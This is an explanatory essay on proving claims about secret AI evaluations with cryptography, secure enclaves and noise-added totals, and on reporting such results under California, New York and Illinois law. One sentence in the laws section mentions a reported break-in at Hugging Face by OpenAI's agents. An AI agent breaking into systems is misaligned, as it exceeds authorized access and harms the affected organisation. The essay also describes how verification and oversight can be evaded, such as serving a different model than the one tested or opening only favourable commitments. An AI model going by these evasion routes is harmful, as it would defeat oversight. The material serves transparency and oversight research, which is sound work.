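When outside reviewers say that withheld evidence supports a published claim, readers have to trust them. Cryptography and specialised chips can replace part of that trust with a check that anyone can run. The first three of the four techniques below prove something about secret information. The fourth lets a developer publish a total without revealing the individual results in it, but does not prove anything.

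| Technique | What goes in | What the public can check | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | A finished document, such as a test report | The document released later is the one that existed earlier | Whether the document is true, and how many others the publisher is holding back |
| Secure hardware | A secret model and a secret test | A sealed processor ran this test on this model and got this score | Whether the chip is secure and the test is any good |
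| Zero-knowledge proof | A secret model and a test that may also be secret | A model with this fingerprint gets this score | Whether the test is any good and customers get the same model |
| Protected total | Results for individual models | A total that is late, grouped or slightly wrong on purpose | Whether the publisher counted honestly |

### Hash commitments

A *hash function* turns a document of any length into a short string of letters and digits. The same document always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its string, or to find two documents with the same string. A developer can therefore publish the string now and the document next year, and anyone can rerun the function to confirm that the document hasn't changed.

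Anthropic did this with software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) appeared in April, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. It discussed several unpatched ones without naming the software, and gave a hash for each document Anthropic was holding back. Anthropic promised to release each document no more than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. The deadline runs from that report, not from the hash's publication, so a flaw that Anthropic was slow to report could stay secret for longer.

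A hash doesn't show that the document contains anything useful. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Until Anthropic releases the files, readers know only that it has committed to contents it will have to disclose.

The hash of a short document can give away its contents. If a developer published the hash of "The model failed 42% of tests", anyone could hash the same sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the document before hashing it, and releasing the number with the document.

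The bigger danger is that a developer commits to many documents and opens only the favourable ones. Suppose a model passes five of 20 secret tests. The developer publishes the hash of each result on a different web page and later opens only the five passes. All five documents are genuine, but readers see a perfect record when the true pass rate is 25%. Similarly, a developer could commit to ten predictions of its next model's score, one for each range of ten percentage points, and open only the one that came true.

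The solution is a single public list with an entry for every planned test and a date for opening each one. If the developer had put its 20 hashes on such a list and opened five, readers would know that the pass rate was between 25% and 100%, and would have good reason to suspect it was near the lower end.

The ledger on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026, has some of these features. If Anthropic withdraws a commitment, the hash stays on the list with a mark beside it. But Anthropic decides which findings to enter. This matters little for a claim that its models found *at least* a certain number of flaws, because each genuine flaw it reveals supports the claim, but it would matter a great deal for a pass rate. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or listed the hash, so an outsider needs a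 dated copy of the page to prove how old a hash is.

### A sealed processor

To show that it ran a test properly, which a hash can't do, a developer could run the test in a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave. This is a sealed area of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner can't see or change what happens inside. The chip signs a statement of what software it is running, using a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.

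Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to use enclaves for safety tests:

1. An auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The auditor and the developer check the enclave's signed statement. The auditor then sends in the test and the developer sends in the model, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's secret.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score.
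4. The enclave signs a record containing the score and the hashes of the model, code and questions, which goes into a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, an enclave checks that its hash matches the one in the log, and signs the answer.

They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter so that it would fit in the enclave's memory. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, and a less compressed version on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

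| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

At the listed prices, using the enclave costs about 48 times as much as running the model on a GPU. The paper's headline figure for its audits is 21.7 times, but the prices give that ratio for the ordinary processor, not the enclave. In the enclave, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) take 15 hours instead of about eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on GPUs could bring the extra cost down to as little as five times.

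Schnabl and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the compression and to the shorter text the model could take in. Lower accuracy is a problem for tests of dangerous abilities because the full model might pass a hacking test that the compressed model fails. The enclave can sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they are equally capable.

Everyone involved must also trust the chip's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. An auditor could run the same test on chips from different makers, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But this makes leaks more likely, because a single compromised chip could expose both the model and the questions. For a test built on classified material, a leak could do more harm than a wrong score.

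### Matching warheads without seeing inside

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. A physical example comes from arms control, where inspectors want to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads, but the country can't let them see the design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to compare a warhead with a reference warhead while revealing nothing about either.

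The inspectors would fire neutrons through each object at an array of detectors, which would normally record an image of the object's insides. The country would secretly load the detectors beforehand with the negative of the image that the reference warhead should produce. If the object matches the reference, the image and the negative add up to the same value everywhere, and the inspectors see a blank. If someone has removed material from the object, the inspectors see a difference.

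A dishonest country might load a false negative that matches a fake warhead. To prevent this, it has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference and which on the object being inspected. A false negative therefore has an even chance of being used on the reference, where it would not produce the expected blank result. Glaser (2015) put the inspectors' confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, though five rounds at even odds would catch a cheat about 97% of the time.

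The inspectors learn only that the two objects match, so they need some other reason to believe the reference is a real warhead. An AI developer's hash of its model has the same limitation. A proof can tie a score to the hash, but it can't show that the hash belongs to the model people care about.

### Proving a model's score

For AI, the proof is mathematical. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration using zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that anyone can check without interacting with the prover. The researchers turned each model into a long list of equations, ran it on test questions in the usual way, and then proved that each answer satisfied the equations for a model with a given hash. The developer could publish the individual proofs or combine them into one that reveals only the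 overall score.

Checking is quick because proof systems of this kind rewrite the equations as polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 5 in which the highest power is the degree. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the verifier compares them at one point chosen at random from *p* possibilities, then:

chance of missing a false calculation ≤ d ÷ p

With a degree of one million and 10³⁰ possible points, the chance is at most one in 10²⁴. The verifier can therefore detect a single wrong step without repeating the calculation. To keep the model secret, the prover mixes in random numbers so that the values it reveals can't be used to reconstruct the weights.

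Producing the proofs was slow. For South and colleagues' small image classifier, which had 19,800 parameters, each answer took 3.1 seconds to prove. For their language model, a nanoGPT with only 250,000 parameters, producing a proof took 2,781 seconds (46 minutes), although checking it took less than 3 seconds. A language model needs a new proof for each token it writes. Proving the results of a test with 1,000 multiple-choice questions and one-token answers would have taken 32 days if the proofs ran one after another.

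The time depends more on the number of calculations than on the number of parameters. An image generator with four times as many parameters as nanoGPT took only 142 seconds.

South and colleagues used public test questions and kept only the weights secret. Their method can also hide the questions, but a score on an unknown test means nothing by itself. They suggested publishing a hash of the secret test and comparing two models on it. A developer could then prove that its new model refuses more of the same hidden requests than the old one. This would support a claim about the direction of change without revealing the requests.

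A developer could also hide the score itself. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives a method for estimating whether a model saw a particular text in training. The proof reveals only whether the score supports the conclusion that it did. A developer could use the same approach to prove that an evaluation score fell below a danger threshold, or to prove which of several published bands it fell in.

### From 250,000 parameters to 400 billion

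Proofs used to be many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), researchers have been closing that gap over the past two years. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a 2024 system, on a 7-billion-parameter model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tests a committed model on text chosen afterwards, so the developer cannot train the model on the test. Its prototype covers only the main operations.

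In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved the output of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token.

| Parameters | Time to produce a proof | Keeps the weights secret | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes | South and colleagues |
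| 7 billion | 6.5 minutes for one run | Yes | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| 13 billion | 2.2 minutes for 512 tokens | Yes | *zkLLMPoT* |
| 32 billion | 1.5 minutes for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | Yes | Solberg, on FlashProve |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the table is only a rough guide, but the progress is still large. By default, FlashProve checks one token after a passage of text, which suits multiple-choice questions. At this speed, a 1,000-question test would take about two and a half hours on one GPU.

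Results are much harder to prove when a test has a model write long answers or use software tools, because the proof has to cover every token, the tools' behaviour and the grading. Many of the most important tests of dangerous abilities are like this.

Solberg's system isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals some values from inside the model, and he estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct secret weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

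Both systems' proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI software rounds slightly differently from one run to the next. The top-ranked next token in Solberg's version matched the original's 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. These differences may have little effect on a test score, but the developer should report the original model's score as well.

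### What exact totals give away

A developer that can't publish results for individual models can still reveal them by publishing totals. Suppose it reports that 12 of 39 models failed a test last month and 13 of 40 failed this month. If the earlier results still stand, the new model failed. Rounding to whole percentages doesn't hide this, because 31% of 39 can only be 12 and 33% of 40 can only be 13.

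The simplest protection is to publish less often. If the next report comes after six new models and gives 15 failures out of 45, readers learn that three of the six failed but not which ones. This doesn't work if all six failed, because a total of 18 out of 45 would show that every new model failed. Delay is most useful when the information only has to stay secret for a limited time. Anthropic's ledger at first gives only a hash and a date for each flaw. It adds the severity once the maintainer has received a report, and names the software only when the disclosure period ends.

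Grouping has a similar effect, provided readers can't subtract one group's total from another's. If a developer reports 13 failures among 40 models and 9 among the 30 with secret weights, it has also revealed that 4 of the other 10 failed.

*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee against such subtraction. The publisher adds a random number to the total, large enough that no single result has much effect on what readers see. For any figure the publisher might release, the rule is:

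chance of that figure if the new model failed ≤ e^ε × chance of that figure if it passed

The same must hold with "failed" and "passed" swapped. The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. For a count, the publisher usually draws the random number *x* from a distribution with density (ε/2)e^(−ε|x|), which is highest at zero and falls equally on both sides. About 95% of the time, the noise is within 3 ÷ ε of zero.

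Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the new model failed. The table shows how far the published total could move that estimate, even if the reader already knows the results of the other 39.

| ε | Size of the noise, 95% of the time | Reader's new estimate lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 1.5 | 5% and 76% |
| 1 | Up to 3 | 14% and 54% |
| 0.5 | Up to 6 | 21% and 41% |
| 0.1 | Up to 30 | 28% and 32% |

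Strong protection makes small counts useless. An error of up to 30 hardly matters for Anthropic's 6,009 confirmed software flaws, because it is only 0.5% of the total, but it could exceed a count of 13 failures among 40 models. Suppose failures fell from 13 to 9 among 40 different models the next year. With ε at 0.1, there would be about a 40% chance that the published number did not fall. Raising ε to 1 would cut that chance to 3% but protect each result less well. With so few frontier models, a developer will often do better to publish a wide band or wait a year.

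The guarantee also weakens with each release. If a developer publishes the same total every month with fresh noise, readers can average the figures, which gradually cancels out the noise. Twelve releases with ε at 1 give the same guarantee as a single release with ε at 12, which is practically no protection. The developer should add noise once and keep publishing the same figure until the results change.

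A dishonest developer could keep redrawing the random noise until the total looked good. To prevent this, a developer could publish the hash of a long secret number in advance, then calculate the noise from that number and the result of a later public lottery draw. Once the results no longer need protection, it could release the secret number so that outsiders could check the calculation.

### The wrong test or the wrong model

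None of these methods improves the underlying evaluation, and South and colleagues acknowledge that a proved result is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. GPT-4 Turbo once scored 5% on a set of software flaws that it could fully exploit with better tools. A zero-knowledge proof of that score would have been valid, but the score would still have understated what the model could do.

The tested model may also differ from the one that customers use. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as switching to a smaller model when demand is high or compressing the model further. The provider could prove that every answer came from the tested model, but Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge occasional answers. If a provider used the wrong model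 for 1% of answers and couldn't predict the challenges, 100 random challenges would catch it about 63% of the time, and 300 would catch it about 95%.

Song proposes committing to the model exactly as the provider runs it, including its hidden instructions, and proving random samples of the calculation behind each answer. This is closer to what customers need, but under the default settings a provider could skip almost half the calculation behind every answer and still pass. Song's full proofs have also been for small models so far.

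Many safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model, and a proof about the model's weights doesn't show that those safeguards were switched on. Such a proof wouldn't have revealed, for example, that Anthropic's conversation filters were missing from its contractor platforms for almost a year. Customers can challenge only the answers they receive, so a company could also prove that every public answer came from the tested model while its own staff used a more dangerous one.

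## How to report progress from evaluations that cannot be released

A proof or an outside reviewer can confirm a result, but someone still has to write the public report, decide what the result is evidence for, and state what is missing. Developers used to make these decisions alone. Several laws now limit their choices, although these laws address redactions in more detail than the claims that remain.

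### What the law requires

California's AI law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model (one that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train). According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers may redact what is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must then describe the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

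The law does not define "character", so a developer might try to comply by writing only "Redacted: trade secret". A note such as "Redacted: two sentences giving the success rate of attacks on each model, withheld until the flaws are fixed" would give readers far more information with almost no extra help to attackers.

The redaction rule covers only what a developer cuts from a document it publishes. The law requires only summaries, so a developer can leave an awkward result out of the summary and have no redaction to describe. A separate rule partly closes this gap by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that boasted of its repairs while hiding that its most dangerous flaw was still unfixed might violate the ban, but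 the state would first have to find out about the flaw, and the redaction rule gives officials no right to read the original documents.

The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, published on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, copies California's redaction rule almost word for word. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed this version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The stricter version she signed in December 2025 would have required developers to give state officials unredacted safety protocols and hire an independent auditor every year (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended transparency rules include neither requirement.

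California's legislators also scaled back their requirements. A draft of SB 53 required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not. Amendments also removed risk assessments of models used inside the company from the public reports, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. The state now receives confidential summaries of those assessments.

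Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this audit a first, with no equivalent in California or New York. From January 2028, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer can insist that the auditor read the material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

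The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that contains the redaction rule and the ban on misleading statements. On a plain reading, this requires someone outside the company to consider whether the redactions were necessary and whether the public claims were fair. Because it is a compliance audit, nobody has to rerun a test. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", so it can redact the auditor's findings about its redactions.

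The auditor must describe in its report its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, but the Act's definitions do not include "financial interest". It is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Accenture runs with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
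|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| What the public gets | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it |
| What the state gets in confidence | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Outsider who must have access to unredacted documents | None | None | The auditor |
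| How long the developer keeps originals | Five years | Five years | Five years, and the audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years |
| First yearly totals of safety incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

The yearly incident totals in the last row will be a new official proxy, but probably a weak one. All three laws define a critical incident narrowly. It must involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test of that behaviour in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not qualify. A good deal could therefore go wrong in a year with a total of zero. If the total is one, people may easily guess which company had the incident.

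European rules rely more on a regulator reading the evidence. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before they put it on the market. They publish a summarised version only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code may therefore give EU officials much more information about a model than American officials have, without telling the public much more.

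Companies can also make voluntary commitments. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around regular public risk reports, from which it may redact sensitive material. In some circumstances, the policy provides for outside reviewers to see the report with few or no redactions. This outside review is closer to the Illinois audit than anything in California's law is, but Anthropic can change its policy at any time.

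### A checklist for evaluation reports

Most of these rules don't specify what a good summary contains. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a detailed standard for reporting results from one kind of test, benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. They wrote its 28 criteria, which fall into six groups, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

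| Group | Criteria | One of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which results would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions were there? |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on during the test? |
| Model performance | 3 | How uncertain is the score? |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How well did people do on the same test? |
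| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would overturn the conclusion? |

Each criterion earns 1 point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it does so partly, and nothing otherwise. Some criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply to tests that people grade and three to tests that a model grades. Therefore, only 23 of the 28 criteria apply to a test with one kind of grader and a human baseline.

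The half-points distinguish a bare disclosure from a useful one. On the criterion about what a score shows, a report earns partial credit if it states whether the score is strong evidence for or against the ability. To earn full credit, it must also give the ranges of scores that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and state whether the evaluators set them before or after running the test.

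In an example answer by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60% and the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill. Publishing this rule in advance would make a report hard to misread, because readers would know that "the model failed" is more informative than "the model passed", and why.

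Under STREAM, a developer can omit a sensitive detail without losing points if it confirms in the report that it gave that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government institute, and the party supplies an attestation about it. The standard also shows how to redact a question while keeping some useful information. One invented example removes the name of the pathogen and the laboratory steps, but still shows that the answer had four secret steps of about 600 words in total and that the question was harder than 54% of those in the test.

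A high STREAM score means that a report is informative, but the model may still be unsafe and the test may still be poor, because a report can describe a useless test perfectly. If readers only add up the points, a developer could make up for leaving out what evidence would change its conclusions by describing its graders thoroughly. The total would then be one more proxy that hides this omission, so readers should look at the individual criteria first.

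McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit this sort of problem. They avoided vague questions, had five people score two real model reports, and then reworded criteria to reduce inconsistency. They also require every answer to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human baseline that exists only in someone else's paper. Staff from METR and SecureBio, among others, helped to write the standard, and both organisations are natural candidates to provide the attestations. An attestation from either should mention that involvement, though it is no reason to reject the standard.

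The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance, published by the government department ISED, covers all kinds of evaluations and has no scoring system. At a minimum, evaluators should state why and how they ran the test, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is, and whether they have a conflict of interest. A report on an evaluation that cannot be released could use both this guidance and STREAM's checklist, because each leaves something out. The checklist has no separate item for conflicts of interest, and the guidance has evaluators share sensitive material with trusted bodies but does not have those bodies tell the public what they concluded from it.

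The guidance is particularly useful on statistical uncertainty. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 may be no better. Calculating this interval requires only the score and the number of questions. When the questions are too dangerous to release, the institute suggests publishing how the evaluators made and checked them, along with facts about the dataset and perhaps some synthetic examples. It warns evaluators to analyse what someone could infer from this material before releasing it. It also worries that very rigid reporting templates would encourage gaming, which is a fair concern about any scored checklist.

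### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written public reports on secret tests for about two decades. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to test the security of each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, including with a mock attack. The NRC must also report to Congress every year, in a classified version and a public one. In the mock attacks, a trained team tries to reach a *target set*, a group of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core.

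The public version gives the number of inspections, the number of exercises in which the defence failed, and the number of findings, separating those of very low significance from more serious ones. It leaves out how the attackers got in and which plants failed. A plant's layout changes slowly, so a published weakness could stay useful to an attacker for years. The NRC also expects a plant to correct a serious weakness promptly or compensate for it with extra protection, so attackers should no longer be able to exploit the weaknesses behind the reported failures.

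Readers therefore learn regularly how many exercises were held and how many were failed, which is more than the US government disclosed when it announced 40 AI evaluations. Much of the criticism has been about the exercises themselves. In 2003 Congress's audit office found that plants had known about exercises well in advance and had put extra guards on duty for them. The next year the industry chose the security firm Wackenhut, which also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. The NRC designs and judges the exercises itself, but critics thought the attackers had an obvious reason to go easy on guards from their own company.

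In 2006 the audit office returned to the question of how strong an enemy the plants must be able to repel. The NRC had weakened some of its staff's proposals after hearing from the industry, and the auditors thought this made it look as if the industry's view of what was reasonable had influenced the decision. The exact standard is secret, so readers of the yearly totals cannot tell whether the guards defeated a serious attack or a modest one.

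An AI institute could easily copy the NRC's format, but it should add what those critics wanted to know: how much warning the developer had, who employed the testers, and who decided what kind of attacker they should imitate. An institute can usually publish all three without naming a model.

### One vague sentence, rewritten

Suppose a government institute announces in March 2027 that it "completed 40 evaluations and fixed 85 flaws". Its private records for 2026 are more informative than these two totals.

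The 40 evaluations include 16 tests of what models can do, which do not look for flaws. Another 12 are safeguard tests, in which a team spent 120 hours on each of 12 models looking for ways to get harmful biological help, and found 120 flaws in total. The other 12 are retests after developers made repairs. Developers reported fixing 102 flaws, but the retests showed that only 85 of the repairs worked. The institute did not fix any flaws itself, because only a model's developer can repair it.

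The year before, the same team had found 96 flaws in six models. The total therefore rose by a quarter while the average fell from 16 to 10, since the institute tested twice as many models. (This is the count equation at work, with the number of units changing and the effort per unit held fixed.) An honest report could look like this:

| Part of the report | What the institute writes | Can it stay if the verdict is secret? |
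|---|---|---|
| Claim | Safeguards against biological misuse were harder for our testers to break in 2026 than in 2025. We found an average of 10 flaws per model, down from 16. | No |
| Hidden quantity | We want to know how often skilled attackers would get harmful biological help from each model. We cannot publish the rates we measured. | Yes |
| Why the proxy tracks it | The same three people spent 120 hours on each model in both years, and we counted every flaw. A second set of attacks, which no developer has seen, also succeeded less often in 2026. | The first sentence only |
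| Denominator and effort | We ran 12 safeguard tests, 12 retests and 16 capability tests. Fifteen models met our criteria, and the developers of three refused. We tested six models in 2025. | Yes |
| Repairs | Developers reported fixing 102 of 120 flaws, and 85 repairs held when we retested them. The other 35 flaws still work. Nine are serious, and the oldest of these has been open for seven months. | No |
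| Changed definitions | We now count rewordings of one attack as a single flaw, and have recounted 2025 in the same way. Under the old rule the averages would be 20 in 2025 and 13 in 2026. | The new rule, without the averages |
| Uncertainty | The average fell by 6 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10. | No |
| What would have reversed the claim | In January 2026 we decided to claim progress only if this interval excluded zero and the second set of attacks also succeeded less often. | Yes, if we publish the rule every year |
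| What we withheld and why | Model names and results for each model, because 35 flaws are still open. Attack methods, because people could reuse them. Capability results, because the government has classified them. | Yes |
| Who saw it | An outside reviewer read all 40 test reports and checked five of her choice against the raw logs. She agrees with the claim but would count two of the 85 repairs as failures. | Her access and checks, without her conclusion |
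| Conflicts of interest | The developers gave us free access to their models and paid us nothing. | Yes |
| Release date | We will publish the counts for each model, with names, in March 2028. We will review the secrecy of the attack methods every year. | Yes |

The line about the proxy matters most, and it is easy to get wrong. By 2026 the testers had another year of experience, which makes the fall more convincing. But some developers had also read the 2025 findings and may have trained their new models to resist the attacks this team used most, so the institute kept a second, private set of attacks.

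The average could also fall without any developer improving, if the companies that joined in 2026 were unusually careful. To check for this, the institute should compare the two years using only companies that took part in both. In this example, seven of the 12 models came from those companies and also averaged 10 flaws, so the newcomers do not explain the fall. If the seven had averaged 15, the institute would have had to rewrite its claim.

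The confidence interval uses the variation between models. Suppose the number of flaws had a standard deviation of 4 in both years. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then:

4 × √(1/6 + 1/12) = 2

With so few models, a 95% interval extends about 2.1 standard errors each way, so the fall is 6 ± 4.2 flaws. If the models had varied twice as much, the interval would have run from a rise of about 2.5 flaws to a fall of about 14.5, and the institute's own rule would have required it to report that it could not tell whether safeguards had improved. Even the narrower interval is calculated as if the models were a random sample, which they are not. Three developers refused a test, and their models may well be worse.

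STREAM asks what would overturn a conclusion, and the rule for reversing the claim gives the answer. The rule has little value unless readers know that the institute wrote it before seeing the results. The institute can publish the rule in January, or publish a hash if the wording is sensitive.

The report should include the reviewer's disagreement over two repairs, even though it changes little. STREAM has a criterion for notable disagreements, and readers have more reason to trust the reviewer's agreement with the rest if she was free to record a small disagreement. The institute could also ask her to judge the redactions by criteria like those METR used for Anthropic.

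If a press office objects that nobody will print a table with 12 rows, it could use this sentence: "Testers found 10 flaws per model in 2026, down from 16, but 35 of the 120 they found still work." This is slightly longer than the original, but it is about the models. The table can go underneath for anyone who wants to check.

### When even the verdict is secret

The last column of the table covers a harder case, in which the government has classified whether safeguards improved at all. The institute then has to remove both the claim itself and every line from which a reader could work out the answer. For example, a reader who has the number of models and the number of flaws for each year can calculate the flaws per model and compare the years.

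The institute could drop either the number of models or the number of flaws. It is tempting to keep the flaws, because 120 sounds more impressive than 12, but the number of models is more useful. It shows how much testing took place and how many developers refused, and it doesn't hint at the result. With the flaws removed, the public statement might be:

"We tested the safeguards of 12 of the 15 models that met our criteria, spending 120 hours on each. Our results are classified. We make no claim about whether safeguards improved."

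Without the final sentence, readers will take a list of hard work as good news. The institute should also avoid softer versions of the same claim, such as "developers responded constructively" or "we are encouraged by what we saw", because if the verdict is secret, these phrases either reveal it or give readers no information.

The repair count is a borderline case. "At least 85 flaws no longer work as we originally found them" is a valid lower bound and does not by itself reveal whether the average rose or fell, so the officials who classified the verdict might let the institute publish the count. But the institute should not report it as progress, because readers would not know whether developers had fixed 85 flaws out of 90 or out of 900.

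The outside reviewer cannot disclose the verdict, but she can confirm that the institute followed its published rule, that the hours and model numbers are right, and that the verdict follows from the evidence she saw. This gives some protection against an institute hiding its failures by classifying them, provided the institute withholds the verdict in good years as well as bad ones and her statement has the same wording every time.

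### Whether fuller reports help attackers

One objection is that a proxy that better informs the public also better informs attackers. The invented report reveals that skilled testers found one flaw for every 12 hours of work and that about three flaws per model are still open. Someone who had assumed the safeguards were solid might then try to break them. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details of dangerous-capability tests carry this risk.

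The objection is strong for model names, attack methods and detailed results on flaws that can still be exploited. It is much weaker for most of the other lines in the table, because they describe the institute and its testing. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how the institute counts rewordings, what would have changed its mind, or how many reports the reviewer read. Attackers can also test a public model themselves, so the average number of flaws is probably more useful to readers who can't run such tests.

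The simplest way to handle the lines that do carry some risk is to publish them after developers have repaired the flaws, although this doesn't work for open-weight models. But a March 2028 report about the models of 2026 will be little help to anyone choosing a model in 2028. It will mostly be useful for checking whether the institute's earlier proxy was any good.

The institute can avoid singling out a weak model by publishing one average for all 12 models, as long as readers can't use its totals to work out a single model's result. But an average of 10 flaws could hide a model with 40, which is the one whose users would most need to know. Developers that did well would also get no credit. As a compromise, the institute can publish the share of models above a fixed limit, such as 20 flaws, if the group is large enough to keep those models anonymous.

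Confidential briefings can get the missing details to people who can act on them. ISED's guidance allows for such briefings, with three audiences much like those in the Frontier Model Forum's tiers. In the invented case, the institute could tell each developer about the flaws in its own model and tell a regulator which model was the worst.

A briefing does not warn the public, however. A hospital that uses the weakest model would see only the average, while the regulator and the developer would know that this model is worse. The institute therefore needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when it will name a model despite the risk. For instance, it could name any model with a serious flaw that the developer has left unfixed for more than six months, but not describe the flaw. Naming a model would tell attackers where to look, so the institute should do it only when silence seems more dangerous.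 But a developer that knew the deadline would have a good reason to fix the flaw before then.
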